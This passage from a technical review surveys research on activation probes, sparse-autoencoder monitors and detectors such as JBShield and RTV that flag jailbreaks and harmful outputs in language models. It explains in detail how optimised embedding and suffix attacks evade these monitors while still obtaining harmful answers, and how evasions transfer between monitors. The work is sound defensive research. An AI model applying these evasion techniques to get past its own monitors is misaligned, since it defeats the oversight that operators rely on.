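The harmful training examples came from the data that Zou and colleagues had used to build circuit breakers. The harmless ones were ordinary conversations and requests that only sound risky. Llama 3 wrote the answers in the harmless examples but not in the harmful ones, so a probe could have learned to recognize Llama 3's writing instead of harm. This is unlikely, because Llama 3 also wrote the harmful answers in the jailbreak tests, and the probes still caught most of them.

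Bailey and colleagues measured recall at a 1% false positive rate. In a few cases, allowing 2% would have raised recall a lot, so a recall of 0% doesn't always mean that the monitor's scores had stopped distinguishing harmful cases from benign ones.

### Ordinary jailbreaks were mostly caught

The researchers first collected successful jailbreaks that nobody had designed to evade a monitor. The probes had never seen a jailbreak in training. This is the share that four of them caught:

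| Jailbreak | Mean difference, prompt | Logistic regression, prompt | Neural network, prompt | Neural network, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.5% | 92.3% | 95.6% | 96.7% |
| PAIR | 0.4% | 64.0% | 83.3% | 96.6% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Many-shot | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-turn | 33.0% | 76.3% | 87.3% | 90.7% |
| Prefill | 99.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Miscellaneous | 28.8% | 58.8% | 66.3% | 90.0% |

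Many-shot jailbreaks fill the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. The miscellaneous group includes distracting instructions and requests in languages that are rare in training data. For the median type of jailbreak, logistic regression and the neural network each detected more than 90%, whether applied to the prompt or the answer.

The mean-difference probe did far worse on the prompt. It is built much like the refusal direction, so its failure on PAIR fits Coalson and Hong's finding that PAIR lowers activation along that direction. But the neural network caught 83.3% of PAIR prompts from the same token, so the activations there still contained information about harm that the mean-difference probe missed.

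Kirch and colleagues found that their probes often failed on unfamiliar jailbreak methods. The results probably differ because their probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, while the harmfulness probes only had to recognize harm. A model could represent harm similarly under many attacks but comply for different reasons.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports internal measurements that help explain the high recall. In Llama 2 and Llama 3, attacks suppressed some attention heads in early layers, but the middle layers kept substantial refusal-related activity even when the attack succeeded. A monitor that covers many layers could detect that activity.

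The result for multi-turn attacks is harder to reconcile with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that their probes classified most tokens in Crescendo's harmful answers as benign. The studies used different conversations and measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted the tokens that a probe labeled harmful, whereas this monitor averaged its scores and compared the average with harmless text. An answer could have few tokens labeled harmful and still score above 99% of harmless answers.

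### When the attacker also targets the monitor

Bailey and colleagues then optimized additions to harmful requests so that the model would answer harmfully and the monitor would give a low score. Carlini used the same joint objective against trapdoors. Their embedding attacks often cut the monitors' recall from 100% to 0% while the model still gave harmful answers about 90% of the time. The attacks evaded every type of monitor tested on harmfulness. One set of added vectors worked across requests, as in the circuit-breaker experiment.

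The monitors generally caught embedding attacks that weren't also optimized to evade them, so the unusual input vectors alone can't explain the low recall. Adding evasion to the optimization goal moved attacks on the undefended model to activations that the monitors missed.

Attacks made of real words were weaker than the embedding attacks. The attacker could see the model's output probabilities and the monitor's score but not gradients, and had to search separately for each of 20 requests. These attacks lowered every probe's recall, but they did not fully evade the monitors that read the answer, and they obtained harmful answers less often. With only 20 requests, each one accounts for five percentage points. The researchers also failed to find real-word additions that worked across many requests.

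It is unclear how much of this gap reflects a real limit on how words can change activations. Searching over words is much harder than adjusting numbers, and the standard GCG search failed here before another method partly succeeded. The text-prompt attacks in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* almost completely evaded HiddenDetect, but that detector is much simpler.

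### A low score without a new route

In one demonstration, Bailey and colleagues displayed a monitor's scores for a harmful answer as a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token. They optimized the attack until the grid formed a QR code for their website, and the model still wrote the harmful answer.

This shows remarkable control over the monitor, but the model's own representation of harm probably did not switch on and off between layers in the shape of a QR code. A simpler explanation is that the attack adjusted parts of the activations that the probes read and the model barely used. Suppose a linear probe computes $w^\top x$, and the rest of the network ignores some direction $c$ that the probe does not. Then

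$$w^\top(x-\alpha c) = w^\top x - \alpha\, w^\top c$$

and the attacker can choose $\alpha$ to make the score as low as necessary without affecting the answer. The harmful answer comes about exactly as before, with some camouflage added.

The distinction affects what a defender should do next. If attacks only add a signal that makes activations look benign, a probe that reads just the parts of the activations the model uses might be hard to fool. If the model can produce the same answer from quite different activations, no such probe may exist. Bailey and colleagues conclude that models can carry out a behavior using many different activations, but low recall alone can't establish that. One check would be to remove the component along the probe's direction and see whether what remains still resembles the activation of an openly harmful request.

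### Which evasions transferred

Attacks optimized against one monitor often fooled others, as the researchers found when they tested each embedding attack on monitors that it had not targeted:

- Attacks on logistic regression also fooled the neural network probe.
- Attacks on monitors of the answer also fooled monitors of the prompt, but not the reverse.
- Attacks on probes did not fool the out-of-distribution detectors.
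- Attacks on the out-of-distribution detector that fits a bell-shaped distribution also fooled probes that read the prompt.

An attacker may not need to know which monitor a defender uses. Adding a second monitor may also add less protection than expected. For example, a probe on the prompt adds little against an attack that has already evaded a probe on the answer.

The second result may arise because every token of the answer draws on the prompt. An attack that makes the whole answer look benign therefore probably has to change how the model represents the request as well, whereas an attack on the prompt monitor only has to change one token's activations.

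Bailey and colleagues offer a speculative geometric explanation for the last two results. Harmless activations form a cluster, and the probe's boundary separates that cluster from the harmful examples. An attack on the probe only has to move activations across the boundary, and they may end up far from both groups, where an out-of-distribution detector would flag them. An attack on the out-of-distribution detector has to move activations into the harmless cluster, which lies entirely on the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

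The picture is convincing in two dimensions, but an activation in Llama 3 8B has 4,096. If harmless activations followed a Gaussian distribution, their squared distance $d(x)^2$ would average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An activation could then score ten standard deviations too high on a linear harmfulness probe while adding only 100 to $d(x)^2$. At a single layer, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag only about 11% of such activations, so an attack could evade it despite the high probe score.

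The geometry does not guarantee the transfer, so it is a finding only about these attacks. It may have happened because the search kept lowering the detector's score well past the threshold, which would have pulled the activations towards the average in every direction. This also makes it less likely that these attacks worked by camouflage along one probe's direction.

The same calculation shows why covering more dimensions doesn't alone make a detector robust. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from Bailey and colleagues' results, because the detectors that failed already used thousands of dimensions.

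Attacks that evade a probe may not evade a classifier that reads only the text. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, an attack on a prompt injection probe did not transfer to such a classifier. But the classifier would be a poor substitute for the probe, because its AUC on the paper's hardest harmless examples was only 0.709, compared with 0.993 for the probe.

### Retraining the monitor more than 70 times

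If only a few kinds of obfuscated activation exist, a defender could collect examples and train a monitor on all of them. Bailey and colleagues tested this with a contest. In each round, the attacker searched for a new embedding attack that fooled the current monitor, and the defender then retrained the monitor on all the attacks found so far.

They ran the contest with two monitors. One was the neural network probe. The other was a growing collection of directions, with a new one added each round:

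$$D(x) = \max_i\, \cos(x, d_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the average activation under the attack from round $i$ and the average harmless activation. The monitor flags an activation that aligns closely enough with any of these directions.

After each retraining, the monitor caught every earlier attack but missed the next one, even after more than 70 rounds. The attacker kept getting harmful answers at a high rate against the neural network, while the rate against the collection of directions fluctuated more and seemed to settle at an average of about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suspect that unlucky searches caused the failures, but the failures might also mean that it was getting harder to evade the monitor and still get a harmful answer.

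In a two-dimensional plot of one layer's activations, successive attacks landed at different points inside the harmless cluster. The researchers conclude that a monitor cannot rely on any single harmfulness direction, and that there are arguably more than 70 such directions.

The first conclusion is well supported for the end of the prompt. The count is less certain because it comes from a contest to find gaps in a monitor, and many gaps can belong to one internal route. Two attacks might lead to the harmful answer in the same way and differ only in how they evade the monitor. The monitor's perfect recall on earlier attacks also may not show that it detects harm. Each attack added the same vectors to every request, so the monitor could have learned to recognize only those vectors. Testing it on harmless requests with the same vectors added would show whether it did.

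Seventy rounds is also a small number in a space this large. Even 70 perpendicular directions would leave more than 4,000 dimensions uncovered at each layer. The researchers acknowledge that the attacker might eventually run out of evasions, although they saw no clear sign of the defender improving.

The experiment's largest gap is that both monitors read only the last token of the prompt. A model's activations could look harmless at that token but clearly represent the harm once the model starts to write. Monitors that read the answer were harder to fool in the other experiments, but nobody retrained that kind of monitor in this contest. The attacks also used embeddings instead of real words, so the contest doesn't establish that real words could produce 70 successive evasions.

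### Making the model easier to monitor

A defender can also keep the monitor fixed and retrain the model. Bailey and colleagues did this with a method they call obfuscated adversarial training. They repeatedly searched for embedding attacks that evaded a logistic regression probe, then adjusted the model's weights so that the probe detected those attacks.

Against the original Llama 3, an attack reached a 95% rate of harmful answers with no detections after about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Against the retrained model, an attack reached 35% after about ten hours, again with no detections. The researchers expect a longer search or a different balance between the two goals would raise that rate.

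The extra effort the attack required is more encouraging than any result in the contest, where retraining the monitor brought no clear improvement. It suggests that the model's freedom to represent harm in different ways comes partly from training, which a defender can change. But the probe still missed every harmful request in the test (0% recall).

### Larger models and attackers who see less

Many real attackers can't see a monitor's exact score, only whether it blocked their request. Bailey and colleagues left that case to future work. *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) tested a similar case on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe combines activations from a whole conversation to decide whether it is high-stakes, meaning it could lead to serious harm or large benefits.

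Language models without access to gradients or activations wrote conversations meant to fool the probe, and after each round they learned which attempts had worked and briefly why. When GPT-5 was the attacker, this feedback helped raise the share of conversations the probe missed from 8% in the first batch to 63.6% in the second half of the rounds. Overall, the probe missed 48.9% of GPT-5's conversations, compared with 3.8% to 36.6% for three weaker attackers.

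Some evasions were surprisingly plain. For example, the probe missed a note telling hospital staff not to program a group of medication pumps, apparently because it read like routine administration. A probe for the same concept on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrongly flagged a cheap purchase of digital brushes whose license used threatening legal language, so both probes seem to have relied partly on tone.

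These misses are weaker evidence about internal routes than the jailbreak experiments are. The attackers wrote both sides of each conversation, and the monitored model never had to produce anything harmful. Another version of GPT-5 judged which conversations were high-stakes, and Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some of its labels. Both probes used a fixed threshold of 0.5, so their miss rates aren't comparable with recall at a 1% false positive rate.

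How an attacker can evade a monitor also depends on which part of the answer the monitor reads. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested probes that read only the first few tokens. On Llama, the probe caught every attack that simply delayed the harmful content, but only 65% of attacks in which the attacker generated 21 variants and chose the one with the lowest score. About 30% of those attacks obtained a harmful answer.

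When attackers instead wrote a harmless opening longer than the probe's window, the Mistral probe stopped none of the answers, and 52.5% of the attacks succeeded. The Llama probe stopped all the answers, but it also stopped every harmless answer in the comparison, so it was probably triggered by the opening itself.

Probing the whole answer closes that gap. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Bailey and colleagues add that some probe architectures are more robust than others, but they still describe their suggestions as a partial fix. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that cover whole inputs to a far larger model. Better designs improved detection but did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

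## Monitors for SQL code and the cost of hiding from them

Jailbreak judges rate how harmful an answer looks, without testing whether its instructions would work. An attack that evades a harmfulness probe could therefore ruin the answer in ways the score does not show. Bailey and colleagues looked for such damage in a harmless task that they could score exactly, writing queries in the database language SQL. The monitor is meant to detect when the model is writing SQL, and the attacker tries to evade it. Running each query on a test database shows whether it is correct.

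### Sparse autoencoders as monitors

The experiment used Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with 26 layers. Two of its four monitors relied on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

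Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature. The function $\sigma$ sets entries below a learned threshold to zero, and $\hat h$ is an approximate reconstruction of $h$ from the features that remain. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and researchers hope that each feature will then match a concept people recognize. The autoencoders here had 16,384 features per layer, about seven times the number of entries in an activation.

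The first monitor used 30 features per layer, which the researchers picked because their automatically written descriptions seemed related to SQL. Its score at each layer was the highest value among the 30. The second monitor was a logistic regression probe on all 16,384 features. The other two were a logistic regression probe and a small neural network, both applied directly to the activations. All four took the highest score across the answer's tokens and averaged it over the layers.

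The researchers then optimized an embedding attack against each monitor to lower its score while keeping the model writing SQL. All four monitors had near-zero recall at a 1% false positive rate, and almost all the answers still contained SQL.

For the monitor that uses hand-picked features, that figure is very weak evidence that the attack worked, because recall at a 1% false positive rate was 0% even without an attack. At a 2% false positive rate, it was 100%. An appendix gives 91% at 1%, which the paper does not reconcile with the 0%. If recall did jump from 0% to 100%, between 1% and 2% of ordinary answers scored higher than the SQL answers and the rest scored lower, so the monitor's AUC must have been at least 0.98. Some of those high-scoring "ordinary" answers may have contained SQL, since the researchers describe removing SQL from only one of the two collections that supplied their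 ordinary training examples. Better evidence that the attack worked on this monitor comes from an example in which the chosen features are active on normal SQL but not on SQL written under attack.

### More layers, fewer correct queries

Without an attack, the model answered 34.8% of 210 test questions correctly. To make hiding harder by degrees, Bailey and colleagues attacked monitors that covered only the first $n$ layers and increased $n$. The model gave fewer correct answers as $n$ grew. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for the correlation of $n$ with the share of correct queries and with the monitor's recall under attack:

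| Monitor | Correct queries | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked features | −0.88 to −0.77 | −0.25 to 0.33 |
| Probe on all features | −0.92 to −0.80 | 0.34 to 0.71 |
| Logistic regression on activations | −0.88 to −0.70 | −0.44 to 0.33 |
| Neural network on activations | −0.82 to −0.57 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

For three of the monitors, covering more layers did not clearly improve detection, but evading them lowered the model's accuracy more. Only the probe on all features also became harder to evade. Bailey and colleagues found that accuracy fell slightly more when the model evaded the two autoencoder monitors, perhaps because these cover more of the features it needs, but they caution against generalizing from one case.

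The loss of accuracy is evidence against the simplest form of camouflage, in which an attacker changes only parts of the activations that the model ignores, because that would have left the queries as good as before. The model could apparently still produce SQL from activations that looked innocent, but it was worse at working out the right query from them.

A less interesting explanation is that any attack on that many layers disturbs the model. Attacking probes for an unrelated concept on the same number of layers would be a useful control. If accuracy fell just as far, the drop would have little to do with hiding SQL. A better attack might also reduce accuracy less, because this one was optimized to reproduce example answers from another dataset, not to write correct queries. Geisler and colleagues' attack on circuit breakers improved greatly once they replaced a fixed target text with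 a goal closer to what the attacker wanted.

### How robust the features are

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used real words to attack sparse autoencoder features, replacing or adding one token in a short text. On Gemma 2 9B, this switched off about 90% of the targeted features. Linear probes on the raw activations still detected the text's overall topic or tone, and their miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points across three models and four datasets.

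The attack targeted only the features, so this result does not show that probes are more robust. When Bailey and colleagues targeted each type of monitor in turn, both failed. The texts in the feature attack were also at most about 30 tokens long, so one token was a substantial change, and the model did not have to carry out any harmful task. Replacing a word with a synonym never switched off a selected feature, although it changed about 30% of the set of most active features.

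Features can also miss a concept even without an attack. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature should cover, so a short list of hand-picked features may have gaps. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, reduced absorption by randomly replacing tokens during training. They also improved performance on unfamiliar data, though that is an easier test than an attack.

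A monitor built on features also has a gap because it reads only $f$, while the model continues from all of $h$, including the remainder $h - \hat h$ that the features leave out. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, made models continue from $\hat h$ at one layer, so everything later layers received from that layer had to pass through the features. Across six models, the median success rate of the GCG attack fell from 55% to 19%, even though the attack could optimize through the autoencoder.

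A stricter limit on active features gave more protection. Suffixes made for undefended models succeeded 0.9% of the time on a version of Gemma 2 9B with about 11 active features, and 21.2% of the time on one with about 310. But even with a bottleneck, an attacker can avoid any particular feature by using others. GCG also aims for a fixed opening phrase, which had made circuit breakers look stronger than they were.

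Defenders can also use features to decide how to steer a model. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, identified features that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then shifted them back. On all four models they tested, this gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than a similar shift computed from raw activations, including on types of attack not used to choose the features. They note that the shift reduces to

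$$\tilde h = h + v$$

with the same vector $v$ for every activation. The autoencoder helps choose $v$ but does not restrict what passes through the model, so an attacker who knew $v$ could try to cancel it. Their tests used jailbreak templates, rewritten requests and PAIR, none of which optimizes for that.

### Training the model to be easier to monitor

A defender can also make attacks harder by retraining the model. After Bailey and colleagues' obfuscated adversarial training, an attack on Llama 3 got harmful answers much less often, even with 16,384 optimization steps instead of 256, though the probe caught none of those answers. The attacks used during training ran for only 32 steps each, so the model may have learned to resist only short attacks.

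*Training against the monitor* examines what this kind of training changed in two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The retrained weights added a signal along the probe's harmfulness direction. Removing that part of the weights lowered the probe's scores, so the signal helped the monitor.

But the signal was not necessary for harmful answers. Removing it changed their average StrongREJECT score by at most about 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the larger model, a strong attack suppressed about two thirds of the signal. In the smaller one, the signal grew under attack, but other changes that made the activations look benign grew much faster. With 256 attack steps, the answers' harmfulness scores averaged about 0.81, and the probes caught none of the 60 test cases for either model.

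The same study concludes that evading the probes lowers the harmfulness score less as attacks get stronger, but its results clearly support this only for the smaller model. There, evasion lowered the score by 0.14 with 32 steps and by 0.05 with 256. In the larger model, it lowered the score by 0.03 with 32 steps, 0.10 with 128, and 0.04 with 256. The study used one retrained model of each size and had no comparison model trained without the defense, so it cannot show how much protection the training added.

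### How far activations can move

Bailey and colleagues' failed search for nearly perpendicular activations that preserve a model's behavior sets a looser limit on attackers. The search minimized

$$D_{\text{KL}} + \lambda\,\lvert\cos(h, h')\rvert$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the change in the model's word probabilities, $h$ and $h'$ are the activations before and after adding the vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

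The researchers varied the number of added vectors, the learning rate and $\lambda$, but no combination lowered the cosine similarity to about 0.3, the level for two unrelated prompts, without ruining the output.

An attacker rarely needs to move activations so far. If $h'$ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with $h$, then the part of $h'$ perpendicular to $h$ is still

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$$

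times the length of $h'$. That could easily be enough to change the score of a linear probe, which reads only one direction. The test therefore rules out a complete change of activations, but it leaves room for the smaller changes that evade monitors. It also measured ordinary conversation, so it does not show how many different activations could lead to a harmful answer.

### When the cost protects anyone

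Losing accuracy matters most to an attacker whose task has many steps. If hiding from a monitor lowered a model's accuracy from 95% to 85% per step, the attacker would hardly notice on a single question. But the chance of getting every step right in a 20-step task would fall from about 36% to 4%, assuming errors are independent.

How much protection a loss of accuracy provides also depends on whether the attacker can recognize a wrong answer. Someone who wants working code can run it, discard the failures and ask again, so lower accuracy mostly means more attempts, though each attempt gives the monitor another chance. Someone following a laboratory procedure may discover an error only after wasting materials, or not at all. But the model needs little reasoning to write a threatening message or state a single dangerous fact, so a loss of accuracy like the one seen with SQL may offer almost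 no protection in those cases.

Studies of ordinary jailbreaks give some support to this distinction. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, then jailbroke them and checked their answers. Accuracy on mathematics fell by up to 92%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. Across the models, accuracy fell by 21.8% of its original value on the science questions that needed the most reasoning, and by 12.0% on biology questions that mostly needed recall.

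The loss was smaller in stronger models, averaging 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. However, a variant of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average in a preliminary test on an agentic task, which suggests that jailbreaks may still reduce even strong models' performance on long tasks.

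These figures do not show how much performance a model would lose when a jailbreak evades an activation monitor, because most of the jailbreaks disguised the text and much of the loss came from the model decoding it. One attack instead added a prefix that fooled a separate classifier. Zhu and colleagues found that prefixes that lowered the classifier's score more did not reduce the model's accuracy more. The model could apparently ignore the prefix and answer as usual.

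Evading an activation monitor without losing accuracy may be harder, because the monitor reads the same activations the model uses to work out its answer. The only evidence so far comes from one small model that got about a third of its SQL questions right to begin with. A stronger model might lose less accuracy, as happened with ordinary jailbreaks. Researchers could test this by making strong models refuse questions with known answers, as Nikolić and colleagues did, and then optimizing attacks to evade probes for the refused topic.

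## JBShield, its break and the detector proposed in its place

The monitors that Bailey and colleagues evaded each detected one concept, such as harm or SQL. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector that flags a prompt only if it finds two. They reasoned that a jailbreak prompt contains a harmful request (the "toxic concept"), which the model still recognizes, and something that makes the model comply (the "jailbreak concept").

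### How JBShield scores a prompt

Each concept is a direction in the activations at the last token of the prompt. To find the toxic direction, Zhang and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless ones at random, subtracted the activations within each pair, and kept the direction that best accounts for the differences. They found the jailbreak direction the same way, by pairing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones. The toxic direction is therefore closely related to the refusal direction, which also comes from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones.

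The JBShield paper interpreted each direction by finding the words in the model's vocabulary that align with it best. In Mistral 7B, the toxic direction matched words such as "caution" and "warning", and the jailbreak direction for several attacks matched "sure" or "yes". But for Puzzler, an attack that gives the model indirect clues instead of a request, both directions mostly matched meaningless fragments.

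For a new prompt $x$, the detector computes two scores:

$$s_t = \cos\big(h_t(x)-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\; v_t\big) \qquad\qquad s_j = \cos\big(h_j(x)-\bar h_{\text{harmful}},\; v_j\big)$$

Here $h_t(x)$ and $h_j(x)$ are the prompt's activations at two layers, $\bar h$ is the average activation for harmless or harmful prompts at the same layer, and $v_t$ and $v_j$ are the toxic and jailbreak directions. The detector flags the prompt if

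$$s_t \ge T_t \quad \text{and} \quad s_j \ge T_j.$$

The defender sets $T_t$ to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and $T_j$ to separate jailbreaks from plain harmful prompts.

JBShield was 95% accurate on average across nine attacks and five models when calibrated with 30 prompts of each kind. But the researchers calibrated it separately for each attack, so these tests assume that the defender has examples of the attack in use.

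JBShield also mitigates jailbreaks by adding the toxic direction to the activations of a flagged prompt and subtracting the jailbreak direction. This cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks designed to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept. None succeeded on Llama 3 8B, but one succeeded 18% of the time on Vicuna 7B.

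### Why requiring both concepts helps an attacker

Suppose both thresholds are 0.5, and four prompts have these scores:

| Prompt | Toxic score | Jailbreak score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |
| Harmless role-play | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| Ordinary jailbreak | 0.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Adaptive jailbreak | 0.45 | 0.9 | No |

The rule makes sense for the first three. The model should refuse the plain harmful request without help, and the role-play is harmless. But the adaptive attacker escapes by lowering one score slightly below its threshold, even though the other score rises.

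Flagging a prompt when either score is high would catch this attack, but it would also flag the harmless role-play. Flagging a prompt when the two scores add up to at least 1.2 would catch both jailbreaks and allow the other two prompts. The attacker could still try to lower the total, but could no longer evade detection by keeping the toxic score just under 0.5 while the jailbreak score stays high.

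JBShield's rule doesn't always let harmless role-play through. Zhang and colleagues took 850 prompts from AutoDAN, an attack that often uses role-play, and replaced the harmful content with harmless content. The detector let through at least 91% of them on three models, but only 19% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. On those two models, the toxic score apparently depends on the jailbreak's wording as well as on harmful content.

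### Breaking the rule

Derya and Sunar attacked JBShield on Llama 3 8B with white-box access, searching for suffixes to add to 100 harmful requests. They compared searches with different goals. An attack succeeded if the model gave a harmful answer and the detector did not flag the prompt, and the rates are shares of the suffixes that each search produced:

| What the search tried to lower | Suffixes produced | Toxic concept detected | Jailbreak concept detected | Attack success |
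|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 98 | 92.8% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Jailbreak score | 100 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both scores, weighted equally | 98 | 72.4% | 27.5% | 14.2% |
| Toxic score | 94 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| Refusal and toxic score | 88 | 0% | 100% | 53.4% |

Derya and Sunar conclude that a successful attack needs to suppress refusal and lower the toxic score, but adding refusal suppression to the search did not increase the number of successes. The search produced 94 suffixes without refusal suppression and 88 with it. The success rates were 50.0% and 53.4% respectively, so each search broke 47 of the 100 requests.

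The toxic and refusal directions come from the same kind of contrast, so lowering the toxic score may already weaken refusal. It is then surprising that suppressing refusal usually left the toxic score high. One possible reason is that the toxic score depends only on the direction of the prompt's offset from the average harmless prompt, and not on its length. If an attack halves the whole offset, the activation moves much closer to harmless ones, but

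$$\cos\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\bar h),\, v_t\big) = \cos\big(h-\bar h,\, v_t\big).$$

The 0% for lowering only the jailbreak score doesn't show that this approach can't work. The search stopped as soon as the detector no longer flagged the prompt, which took only a few steps, and its objective didn't reward weakening refusal.

The jailbreak concept stayed active in every successful attack, but a defender might not be able to flag prompts using the jailbreak score alone. JBShield sets the threshold for that score without using any harmless prompts. Making a request look less harmful moves it away from the average harmful prompt, and that shift might itself raise the jailbreak score. If so, many ordinary prompts would also exceed the threshold.

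Derya and Sunar repeated the combined attack after recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 prompts of each kind. The attack succeeded 43.6% to 64.1% of the time, so the weakness did not depend on one unlucky calibration.

The combined attack succeeded 30.7% of the time against the full pipeline. Derya and Sunar apply the two parts of the mitigation step independently, so for these prompts the step subtracted the jailbreak direction but did not add the toxic one. That cut the successes from 47 to 27, which suggests that the jailbreak direction helped cause compliance, although they did not test whether subtracting a random direction would have done the same. Zhang and colleagues describe the mitigation step as acting only on prompts that the detector flags, in which case it would not have acted on these attacks and all 47 would have succeeded.

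The original 0% on Llama 3 therefore came from a weak test. It is hard to tell what was wrong with the test because Zhang and colleagues did not describe their adaptive attack in enough detail for Derya and Sunar to reproduce it.

### Representation Trajectory Verification

Derya and Sunar next measured how strongly the evasive prompts aligned with the refusal direction at several layers. At layer 18, their alignment was between that of harmless and openly harmful prompts. By layer 32, the last layer, it had moved back towards that of the harmful prompts. Some sign of harm had therefore survived, and a detector that compared layers might pick up the inconsistency.

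Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures this alignment at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens:

$$F_{l,p}(x) = \cos\big(r_l,\, h_l^{(p)}(x)\big)$$

Here $r_l$ is the refusal direction at layer $l$, and $h_l^{(p)}(x)$ is the activation at that layer and token position $p$. The 15 values form a profile $f(x)$. RTV then measures how far the profile is from the average profile of harmless prompts:

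$$d_+(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_+)^\top \Sigma_+^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_+)}$$

This is the Mahalanobis distance, the measure behind the bell-shaped detector that Bailey and colleagues evaded, with $\mu_+$ and $\Sigma_+$ computed here from harmless profiles. RTV computes a similar distance, $d_-(x)$, from harmful prompts, and flags $x$ if

$$\min\big(d_+(x),\, d_-(x)\big) > T.$$

RTV therefore flags only profiles that resemble neither group. It relies on the model itself to refuse openly harmful requests.

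Because RTV uses only 15 values, one extreme value is less likely to get lost than it would be among the thousands in whole activations. A value ten standard deviations from its average gives a distance of at least 10, well above RTV's threshold of about 4.7. The disadvantage is that RTV ignores almost everything else in the activations. Llama 3 8B produces 61,440 numbers at three layers and five tokens, and RTV reduces them to 15.

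### Detection results

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield, using 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts for comparison, and it reached an AUC of 0.99. RTV detected all 164 attack prompts at a 5% false positive rate and 81% of them at 1%. With 200 comparison prompts, though, the 1% result depends on about two false alarms.

RTV needs no jailbreaks for calibration, but its designers chose layers 18 and 32 after seeing how their attack behaved there. Comparing layers added little in this test. With only the five values from layer 18, the detector caught 97.6% of the attacks, with an AUC of 0.99.

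They then tried RTV on 50 prompts from each of the nine attacks in the JBShield paper. It caught every prompt from five of them and 96% of jailbreaks that people had shared online. It did worse on the other three:

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

The comparison favors JBShield because it had 30 examples of each attack for calibration. Its figures also match the accuracies in the original paper, which count harmless prompts as well as jailbreaks, so the two columns may not measure quite the same thing.

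Derya and Sunar attribute the PAIR result to its fluent rewording, which they say produces activations close to those of harmless prompts. RTV also accepts openly harmful prompts, so another possibility is that some PAIR prompts resemble those. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR left the refusal direction active at a late layer in a closely related model.

The harmless prompts used to test RTV were ordinary instructions. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects would be a harder test, since their profiles might also lie between the harmless and harmful groups, where RTV flags prompts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* reports such a test on other detectors. A last-layer classifier wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 32% of harmless prompts containing alarming keywords. For HiddenDetect, which measures similarity to a refusal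 vector, the rate rose only from 5% to 6%.

### Does suppressing refusal conflict with looking normal?

Derya and Sunar also designed two attacks with full knowledge of RTV, combining refusal suppression with a term meant to make the profile look harmless. On 100 requests each, the attacks succeeded 4% and 7% of the time. The more successful one averaged 514.5 search steps, about 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield.

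They attribute this resistance to a conflict between the attacker's goals. The attacker has to push the activations at layer 18 away from the refusal direction to get a harmful answer but, they argue, has to keep them aligned with it to look harmless.

Their own definition contradicts this. They compute the refusal direction in the usual way, as $r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$. Therefore

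$$r^\top\mu_{\text{harmful}} - r^\top\mu_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert r\rVert^2 > 0,$$

so harmful prompts must on average have the higher reading along it. Their plots show positive readings for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts, which means the direction in the plots must point the other way.

Suppressing refusal moves a harmful prompt towards the harmless average, whichever direction that is. The attacks on JBShield had readings near zero at layer 18, apparently because they had moved only part of the way. To make a prompt look harmless at that layer, an attacker would need to move it further in the same direction.

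Evasion could still be difficult for other reasons. The attacker has to bring 15 related values into a normal range together, and later layers may undo a change made at layer 18. Unlike a true conflict, which would limit every search, these are control problems that a better search might solve.

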